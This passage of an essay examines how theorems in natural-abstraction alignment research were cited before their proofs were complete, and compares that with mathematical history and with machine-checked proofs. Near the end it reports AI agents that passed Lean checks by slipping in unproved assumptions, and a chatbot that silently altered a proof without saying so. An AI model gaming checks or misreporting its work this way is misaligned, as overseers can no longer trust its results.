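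Only one of the five citations of the Telephone Theorem in the table mentions the gap, and it is a comment by a reader who had worked through the argument. The theorem turned out to be true, so readers who trusted the other four citations did not come to believe a false result. But the wording of those four did not depend on whether anyone had finished the proof, so it could have been the same for a false theorem.

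The citations of August and September 2025 are different, because *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* contained a complete argument that its authors believed. "We have a proof" fairly described what they had published, but readers could not learn from it whether anyone else had checked the resampling theorem, which was one day old.

Wentworth and Lorell immediately suggested a practical use for the new theorem. Stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in a data set, since one only has to find three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. They thought the new theorem made the next step clear: compute the deterministic constraint connecting the three. Anyone who started on this in September would have been relying on a step that failed in October.

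The theorems in the paper that Wentworth and Lorell posted in September don't rely on that step. Only the forum post introducing the paper used the unproved theorem, to argue that restricting attention to deterministic latents loses nothing.

*Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, posted in February 2023, is unusual in reporting less support for the maximum-entropy claim than had already been announced. It mentions only two arguments and some empirical evidence, and says that a rigorous general proof would be difficult, although Wentworth had announced "a satisfying proof" two months earlier. The two arguments date from May 2022 and were published with a list of their shortcomings. The author may not have seen the December announcement. Either way, citing the older post gave a more accurate picture than citing the newer one would have, because readers could inspect the reasoning in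 the older post.

### Theorems cited for more than they establish

The first part of Wentworth's hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, a summary "much lower-dimensional than the system itself" can represent the information that is relevant far away. In February 2022, after sketching the results on redundant information, Wentworth wrote that "this claim is now basically proven", provided that the proofs held up and the loopholes weren't critical, but conceded in the next sentence that the "dimension" of the summary "hasn't actually been addressed yet".

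Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in *Natural Abstractions* that the claim is specifically about the dimension. The theorems put no limit on it, as the earlier example of the perfect copyists shows. The three agreed that our universe has good small summaries, but thought the evidence for this came from examples and intuition.

Wentworth accepted the objection and admitted being overexcited. Based on intuitions from physics, Wentworth had expected deterministic constraints to be low-dimensional in practice, but now thought this was arguably not true in general.

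*Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* quotes another passage in which Wentworth cites the Telephone Theorem as showing that distant parts of a system interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary". Chan, Lang and Jenner call this false as a description of the theorem, and suspect that the notation contributes to the mistake. Wentworth writes the summary of message *n* as *fₙ*(*Mₙ*), which looks like a short list of features but stands for P(*M*₁ | *Mₙ*), which assigns a probability to every possible original message. If the original has 20 binary digits, the summary is a list of more than a million probabilities.

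Later retellings of the same theorem also dropped a qualification. In the original post, information survives only if nearly all the later messages conserve it "nearly-perfectly", and a section explains that the constraints may hold only in the limit. In the interview, Wentworth said "arbitrarily perfectly conserved", which keeps the idea of a limit. But in the project update, information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost", and the constraints are quantities that are "exactly equal" in two parts of the system. By February 2023, in *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts*, every interaction has to conserve the information perfectly.

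That last version is false, as the earlier string example shows. Six weeks later, Chan, Lang and Jenner guessed that many people would miss this, especially those who knew the theorem only from a summary.

The project update lists the uniform distribution among the exponential families that the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem is about, but doesn't mention the exception for samples whose range is unknown.

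The theorems are weakest as support for the hope that people will recognize the concepts inside an AI system, because they measure how much information two things share, not how hard it is to extract. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the difference with a scrambling function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled text contains all the information in the original, so the two match perfectly by that measure, but a person who has only the scrambled text can't read it. Two minds could likewise share all the relevant information and still be unable to understand each other.

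Chan, Lang and Jenner blamed the informal style of the posts, which makes it "easy to mix up conjectures, proven claims, and conceptual intuitions". A short chain of reasoning in *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* shows how this can happen:

1. Maximum-entropy distributions are usually exponential families, so the conserved quantities "should" correspond to a sufficient summary.
2. "We can probably say" that every sufficient summary corresponds to some set of conserved quantities.
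3. Conserved quantities correspond to symmetries by Noether's theorem, which belongs to classical mechanics, though a similar principle "seems to hold generally".
4. "Therefore, sufficient statistics = conserved quantities = symmetries."

The author hedged each of the first three steps but not the conclusion. The whole post is labeled "slightly pruned brainstorming", so nobody who reads it from the top should be misled. But someone who quotes only the conclusion would present an equation without showing that it depends on three guesses.

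It's hard to say how much these overstatements affected people. One of the three people who wrote *Natural Abstractions* later recalled that some junior researchers had "a rosy picture of how much progress there'd been", and that correcting it was part of the reason for writing the review. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't separate the effect of the theorems from that of Wentworth's general optimism. Wentworth had also described the core theory as "80% nailed down". All three reviewers rejected that judgment, but no theorem could confirm or refute it.

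### How far the corrections traveled

In five of the fourteen citations, the writers told readers that a proof had failed, that a result had become less relevant, or that a theorem was open again. All of these writers were close to the error. Lorell had co-written the false resampling theorem, and Gillen and Harwood had found the flaw in it. Wentworth had told Chan, Lang and Jenner in person about the failed maximum-entropy proof. The sampling method makes this pattern more likely, because links from a correction often lead to other work by the same people.

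Only *Abstractions are not Natural* was written after a correction and by someone who had no part in that correction. Its author, on an "initial foray" into the literature, mentions the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois work in a parenthesis, as research suggesting that the world may have an objective set of abstractions. That theorem had a full proof by then, but its hoped-for connection to abstractions had depended on the failed argument. Neither the post nor the long discussion underneath mentions this. One commenter described the theory's foundation as "proving things about the distribution of environments" and gave most of the credit to the redundancy hypothesis, although in March 2023 the claims about redundancy had been the ones with only sketches or informal arguments.

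Most older citations were left unchanged. The project update still has the sentence about quantities that are "exactly equal", although *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* quotes and criticizes it. *Abstraction As Symmetry and Other Thoughts* has no note about the failed proof, and the December 2022 announcement was never amended. The exception is the August 2025 announcement of the theorem on deterministic latents, which now has a notice that a step was invalid, that its authors couldn't repair it, and that a new proof followed a year later.

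Automatic link lists partly make up for this. When a new page links to a post, the site adds that page to a list at the foot of the post. The criticism of the project update therefore appears under the update, fifth of 13 links. However, the order depends on readers' votes, and the list doesn't mark corrections. The same criticism is seventeenth of 36 links under *The Telephone Theorem*.

The lists also show only direct links. A correction that links to the original announcement will appear under the announcement, but not under the posts that cited it, unless the correction links to each of those too. Someone who had cited the announcement would have to return to it, notice the new link and decide to act on the correction.

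News that a result has since been proved is no more likely to reach readers than news that it is unproved. The full proof of the Telephone Theorem is in a document that accompanies *Natural Abstractions*, but the theorem's own post has no note that the missing case has been proved. Someone who reads the post today could reasonably cite the theorem as having only a proof sketch, years after the full proof appeared.

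There is less wording to classify for LF-duality, the infra-Bayesian theorem that turned out to need a fifth condition. Kosoy's November 2021 work on physicalism refers readers to the December 2020 posts for the theorem, which counts as citing it as proved. Relying on those posts is harmless if the space is compact, but readers who don't know about the correction wouldn't think to check whether it is.

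Gelb's 2025 sequence expands the proof of the older proposition it uses, so readers don't have to trust that the 2020 post proved it. This is practical for one proposition, but much less so for a theorem whose corrected proof is more than a hundred pages long.

### Status in surveys and rankings

LessWrong holds an annual review in which users vote on which older posts have held up over time, and the site features the top fifty or so. The results for 2021 link to both *The Telephone Theorem* and the project update. A vote total combines many judgments, such as whether a post is clear, inspiring or useful, and none is specifically about the proof.

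Written reviews can include details that a ranking omits. One reader of the Telephone Theorem post praised "a great theorem", while another explained which part had no proof. A reviewer of the project update approved of Wentworth's reporting but advised most people to wait for the final results, since the contents would probably change.

The 2024 and 2025 editions of *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, a broader survey of the field, both link to *Abstractions are not Natural*, a criticism of the hypothesis that doesn't mention which theorems have proofs. Judging by the site's link lists, neither edition links to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, where Wentworth and Lorell set out the stricter definition. The 2025 edition came out two months after the resampling theorem failed, and it doesn't appear to link to the announcement of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃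 Deterministic Natural Latent)* either. If the survey omits a theorem, it gives no false information about the proof, but readers who have already heard of the theorem won't learn there that it is unproved.

*Natural Abstractions* is the only survey in this group that records the status of each result. Its mathematical section opens with a note on which proofs are now formal and which claims still need work. It also divides Wentworth's hypothesis into nine smaller claims and identifies several that no theorem supports. One of the three authors later judged this breakdown much clearer than any earlier writing on the hypothesis, partly because it made it easier to see which claims the theorems supported.

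They took similar care with a result that Wentworth had told them about but not published, a version of the Telephone Theorem that needs no chain of messages. They described it as unpublished and offered a sketch of their own understanding:

1. Take *n* variables that together give some information about a target *Y*. Remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about *Y*.
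2. The losses can't add up to more than *H*(*Y*), the entropy of *Y*. At least one of the *n* losses is therefore no larger than *H*(*Y*)/*n*.
3. At that step, removing any one of the remaining variables would lose no more than this. If *Y* has 20 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, the loss is at most 0.02 bits.

Chan, Lang and Jenner called it a proposition that any information the remaining variables give about *Y* at that point is almost fully redundant. They called it a hypothesis that interesting abstractions are found at such points. The distinction matters because the proposition also holds when the remaining variables give no information about *Y*.

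The review's labels could mislead someone reading quickly. It uses the heading "Theorem (Informal)" for the claim that every summary from the Telephone Theorem is a function of the redundant information. Directly below, its three writers say that they haven't formalized the argument and "can't be quite sure that this claim can be proven".

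## How mathematics handles results announced without published proofs

In 1993 and 1994, mathematicians argued about missing proofs in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn started the argument with an article about results that people announce as theorems but never fully prove. One of the two was then the *Bulletin*'s editor for research announcements, which are short papers that state a new theorem before the full proof is in print.

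### The 1993 proposal

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), welcomed speculation but objected when authors presented it as established fact and claimed full credit for it. They compared mathematics with physics, where theorists propose ideas and experimenters test them, and argued that proof tests mathematical ideas as experiment tests physical ones.

Jaffe had himself been affected by such an announcement. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced that phase transitions (abrupt changes, like water freezing) occur in quantum field theory. Jaffe and two colleagues were interested in the same problem, but resumed work on it only two years later, when still no proof had appeared. They eventually found two proofs. A couple of years after that, Dobrushin and Minlos retracted their announcement. The result was true, but the announcement had probably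 delayed its proof.

Jaffe and Quinn traced the problem to the way mathematicians give credit. Someone who proves another person's conjecture gets most of the credit for the theorem. If the other person has already claimed it as a theorem, the same work counts as filling in details. Capable people therefore avoid the work, which creates what Jaffe and Quinn called a "dead area", and the gap gets filled much later, if at all, often as a by-product of something else.

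They proposed that authors without a complete proof write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show", and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally, the title would include a word like "speculative", so that readers of later papers would see the warning in the citation. They also wanted authors to reserve a major share of the credit for whoever eventually proves the result, and journals to publish research announcements only as summaries of full versions already accepted for publication.

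In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn stressed that they did not object to circulating announcements informally, which would presumably include posting them on a forum. But they wanted anyone who cites unpublished work to distinguish announcements from complete preprints, and four of the five early citations of the Telephone Theorem discussed in the previous section didn't make that distinction.

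### Objections about credit and honest mistakes

Before the article appeared, the *Bulletin*'s editor sent it to several people, including those it named, and invited replies. In *Editor's column*, Palais warned readers not to treat the replies as a referendum.

Michael Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that authors should separate proved results from heuristic ones but found the article's tone too authoritarian. He also disagreed with the article about credit. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty and better analysts supplied correct proofs, yet mathematicians still honor Hodge for the idea. On this view, the credit each person deserves depends on how much of the difficulty was in the idea and how much was in the proof.

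The historian Jeremy Gray pointed out that labels can't reveal an honest mistake, because an author who believes a faulty proof will label the result as proved. Under the 1993 rules, Wentworth and Lorell could therefore have called their August 2025 resampling result a theorem.

Morris Hirsch, a mathematician at Berkeley, supplied an unusually old example of a promised proof. In 1799 Gauss proved the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every non-constant polynomial has a root in the complex numbers. The proof relied on a fact about curves that Gauss thought nobody had ever doubted, and he offered to prove it "on another occasion" if anyone wanted him to. Nobody filled this gap until 1920. (Other proofs of the theorem appeared much sooner.) Hirsch, Jaffe and Quinn, and another respondent, Saunders Mac Lane, together mention enough dates to calculate several lags:

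| Result | First announced | Full proof | Lag in years | Who supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauss's fact about curves | 1799 | 1920 | 121 | Someone else |
| Dehn's lemma, first published with a faulty proof | 1910 | 1957 | 47 | Papakyriakopoulos |
| Kolmogorov's theorem on the stability of certain motions | 1954 | 1959 and 1962, for two versions | 5 and 8 | Arnold; Moser |
| Results of Goresky and MacPherson | 1980 | 1988 | 8 | The announcers |

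The people in the debate chose these cases because they were striking, so the table says nothing about how long mathematicians usually take.

### Thurston's two fields

Jaffe and Quinn used William Thurston's geometrization theorem, about the possible shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces, as an example of a claim whose proof "was never fully published" and which became a roadblock for others. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), a paper on proof and intuition, notes that people who quote Thurston's reply often forget that he was defending his own work.

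Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians exist to help people understand mathematics, and that proofs are one way to do so. Much of what a field knows is in the heads of its members, who can explain an idea to one another in minutes when a paper would take days to read. He thought reliability came mainly from people thinking critically about ideas and only secondarily from checking documents line by line, though he didn't want lower standards of proof.

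Thurston's evidence was a comparison of two fields he had worked in. The first was foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. As a young mathematician he proved a series of major theorems there and published at least the most important ones. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it. Thurston blamed his papers, which were hard for newcomers to follow, and the shortage of theorems for which anyone else could get credit. He thought the field still had interesting questions.

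In the second field, three-dimensional spaces, Thurston deliberately took a different approach. He mailed lecture notes to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, explained the background, and was slow to publish proofs of everything he could prove. At a 1980 workshop, he found he could explain parts of the argument to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour with analysts, and for other parts it was the reverse. Other people later found their own proofs of the geometrization theorem, and the field thrived.

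Thurston's experience seems to contradict the "dead area" argument, since people left the field with more published proofs while the one with fewer grew. But these are only two cases, both described by Thurston, who had a stake in them, and they differ in more than publication. The foliation papers might have done less damage if they had been easier to read. The people who learned about three-dimensional spaces also had hundreds of pages of Thurston's notes and could ask him questions. Armand Borel, another respondent, suspected that weak foundations were harming Thurston's program, and Thurston regretted not having published more.

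Jaffe and Quinn answered that Thurston could learn from conversation because he was exceptionally able and well connected. People far from the main research centers, or reading decades later, have only the written record. Readers of Wentworth's December 2022 post also had only the written record when the maximum-entropy proof failed.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles announced in 1993 became a test case during the debate between Thurston and Jaffe and Quinn. Thurston cited it as a proof that experts had quickly accepted on the basis of its main ideas. Jaffe and Quinn replied that its details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The proof did have a gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair with Richard Taylor's help. The experts were right about the theorem, but they couldn't have known from the main ideas alone that the repair would succeed.

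### The quasithin gap

Jaffe and Quinn's list of successes included the classification of finite simple groups, which they wrote that mathematicians had "achieved", although nobody had finished proving it. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification lists all of them, as infinite families and 26 exceptions.

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups works by elimination. About 100 mathematicians divided the possible simple groups into cases and tried to show that each case contains only groups on the known list. If the proof of one case is missing, an unknown group could exist there. The quasithin groups were one such case. They roughly resemble small groups of matrices over number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0.

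Geoff Mason announced a classification of the quasithin groups in about 1980, and in 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated the project, declared the whole classification complete. But Mason never published his part. Michael Aschbacher's *Quasithin Groups* (1998) explains that a few people had copies of a large manuscript, which Mason had distributed slowly, one section at a time, so people didn't realize until the 1990s that it was incomplete. Aschbacher wrote a continuation that started where the manuscript stopped and assumed the results Mason claimed to have proved. On a superficial reading, however, lemmas seemed to be missing even from the part Mason had covered. Aschbacher thought Mason could complete the proof with enough work, but Mason had moved on to another subject and wasn't interested.

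Other mathematicians knew only part of this. In the 1994 replies to Jaffe and Quinn, Mac Lane wrote that a small part of the classification was "not yet published", while Hirsch had heard that some parts had never been completed and asked whether somebody should say so publicly. An outsider couldn't tell whether the proof was unfinished or only unpublished, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to rely on the theorem.

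Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started a new and more general proof in January 1996, according to the abstract of their 1998 progress report *Quasithin Groups*, which has the same title as Aschbacher's paper. They published the proof in November 2004 in two volumes totaling about 1,200 pages, about 24 years after Mason's announcement and 21 years after Gorenstein's.

Group theorists had relied on the classification before its proof was complete. In a 2004 article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher wrote that virtually none of the major problems open before 1980 were still open, and he credited the method of reducing them to questions about simple groups. For more than two decades, then, a good deal of published mathematics depended on a case without a full proof. The new proof turned up no unknown groups, so that work was safe. If there had been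 one, mathematicians would have had to recheck every argument that relied on the list of simple groups.

### Checking the classification by computer

On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the entire classification. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean code. Most of the errors they found in the published proof were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also had to make 34 noteworthy departures from the published argument.

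One error stood for 22 years in Aschbacher and Smith's work, the full proof that closed the gap in 2004. A Chinese account of the project, 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), describes a lemma stating that two quantities are always equal. The agents found a group for which one quantity is 1, although the equation requires it to be 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later step had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

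The most serious problem was in a 1986 paper by John Walter on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main tools of the classification. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on a family of groups always produces groups in the same family. The agents found an exception. The theorem was still true, but Axiom needed a new way to prove it. After the company consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, the agents constructed and formalized a new result that completed the proof when combined with known results.

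Even a refereed proof that specialists have used for decades can contain false steps, so independent checking doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct. But all the errors were repairable, which supports Thurston's view that experts are good at recognizing sound ideas even when the details are wrong.

### Full versions and conference abstracts

Theoretical computer scientists routinely defer proofs. They publish much of their best work at conferences, whose proceedings have traditionally limited the length of papers. Authors state their theorems, prove what fits, and refer readers to a "full version" for the rest. Often the full version is already on a public preprint server, so the proofs are available immediately, as they were with the infra-Bayesian proof posts, but sometimes it has not been written yet.

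This is safer than a forum announcement because reviewers usually receive the omitted proofs with the submission, typically as an appendix. But they have many papers to review in a few weeks and may not read the appendix closely. A journal version would get a slower review, but authors who already have credit for the conference paper have less reason to write one.

It is unclear how many promised full versions never appear. Someone could find out by taking all the papers from one year's conference and searching for their full versions five years later.

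Medical researchers have counted how often results presented at conferences are later published in full. The 2018 Cochrane review *Full publication of results initially presented in abstracts*, by Roberta Scherer and colleagues, combined 425 reports covering about 307,000 conference abstracts. Researchers later published full results for about 37% of the abstracts, and were more likely to do so when the results were positive.

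That publication rate is a poor guide to theorems. A conference abstract normally summarizes a completed study, so the data exist even if the article never appears. With an unproved theorem, the evidence itself may not exist. The main harm from unpublished medical studies is also different, because disappointing results are more likely to be missing and this distorts the overall picture of a treatment, whereas one correct proof settles a theorem regardless of how many other attempts failed. The rate also counts any abstract that led to a full article, whether or not its conclusion held up.

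A conference program lists every abstract, including forgotten ones, so the reviewers could start from the announcements and look for the articles. A census of forum theorems would also have to start from the announcements and then look for the proofs.

### What a forum could adopt

Most of these practices would work on a forum, at very different costs to the author:

| Practice | Cost to the author | Case where it might have helped |
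| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the result's status in the title and keep it up to date | A few minutes, and a less impressive title | The Telephone Theorem, sketched in 2021 |
| State the theorem exactly, with all its conditions | Hours or days | Kosoy's regret bounds, with "gap" undefined |
| Offer shared credit to whoever completes the proof | Part of the credit | Wentworth's two theorems of 2021 |
| Show a written proof to another researcher before announcing | Weeks or months, plus the other person's time | The maximum-entropy claim of December 2022 |
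| Publish a machine-checked proof | Days to months, and some computing | The resampling theorem of August 2025 |

Putting the proof's status in the title is the easiest option to start with, since authors already edit titles for other reasons. For example, the title of Abram Demski's job advertisement now begins with "[Closed]". The status would also appear in the site's automatic link lists. But somebody has to update it, and authors have often left old posts unchanged after a proof failed or appeared.

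Showing someone a proof before announcing a theorem resembles a practice Hirsch valued in the *Bulletin*'s research announcements, whose editors, as he understood it, insisted on seeing a write-up. It would reduce some of the speed that makes a forum useful, and if it were required, some authors would probably keep promising ideas to themselves.

Machine-checking a proof used to be impractical for a forum post, but it can now be cheap. Thurston wrote in 1994 that formal proofs were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, though he expected useful programs before many years had passed. Josef Urban has since reported that a language model produced about 130,000 lines of formal proofs from a topology textbook in two weeks around the end of 2025, using a subscription that cost about $100.

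A textbook is easy to formalize because its definitions are settled and its proofs are detailed. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a formal proof has to include the steps people skip and can build only on the small part of mathematics that somebody has already formalized. Anyone formalizing infra-Bayesianism would first need to define its sets of measures and prove their basic properties. The effort might be worthwhile, since Lean would have required a definite topology in the duality theorem and would have rejected the faulty step that Appel later found.

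Faster formalization also matters to authors who, like Wentworth in his dispute with Jenner, don't want to polish a theorem they may soon replace, because discarding a proof is less painful if it took a few days of computing instead of months of work. It may also reduce the problem of dead areas, because completing someone else's sketch need not take up so much of a career.

A formal proof alone doesn't meet Thurston's main concern, which is human understanding. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis and, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports, released roughly 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem, but they can't learn much from code that no human could read in full. A forum author who publishes only a formal proof would leave readers with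 a similar problem on a smaller scale.

### What a machine check leaves open

Lean can't check whether a formal statement is the one the author meant. Early on, agents at the company Axiom sometimes "proved" a result by adding an unproved assumption, and Lean accepted the proof because the conclusion did follow from the assumption. According to 机器之心, Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions.

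The same could easily happen with a forum theorem. Someone could formalize the Telephone Theorem only for messages that lose no further information, the case Wentworth proved in 2021. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw "machine-checked" beside the title would wrongly conclude that the proof also covered gradual loss.

A machine check also doesn't verify the written proof that accompanies the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed this with the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factorization, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², without mentioning the change, and the Lean proof passed the check.

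They found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. The formal proof still establishes the main theorem, but a researcher who borrowed the lemma from the paper would be using a statement that Lean hadn't checked.

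People can reduce this risk by reporting exactly what the computer verified. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) tabulates the statements proved in Lean, with the form in which each was proved, and then lists those that were not formalized. *A Machine-Checked Proof that Gardam's Ã₂ Lattice Does Not Have Unique Products* (2026) explains that the theorem's relevance to a larger conjecture depends on a property taken from earlier work. Either kind of explanation would fit in a paragraph at the top of a forum post.

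Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the English one. For part of the Yang-Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematics of particle physics, OpenAI asked five outside physicists to do this. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed the match in November 2026 but said they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Comparing statements takes much less work than checking a proof, but it requires knowledge of the subject.

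For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program could compare the theorem stated in a proof with the formal statement already in Lean's main library. Most theorems announced on the forum have no such formal statement. An author who isn't ready to prove a result could still write one and post it with the announcement. Readers could then debate whether it expresses the intended claim before anyone spends a month proving it.
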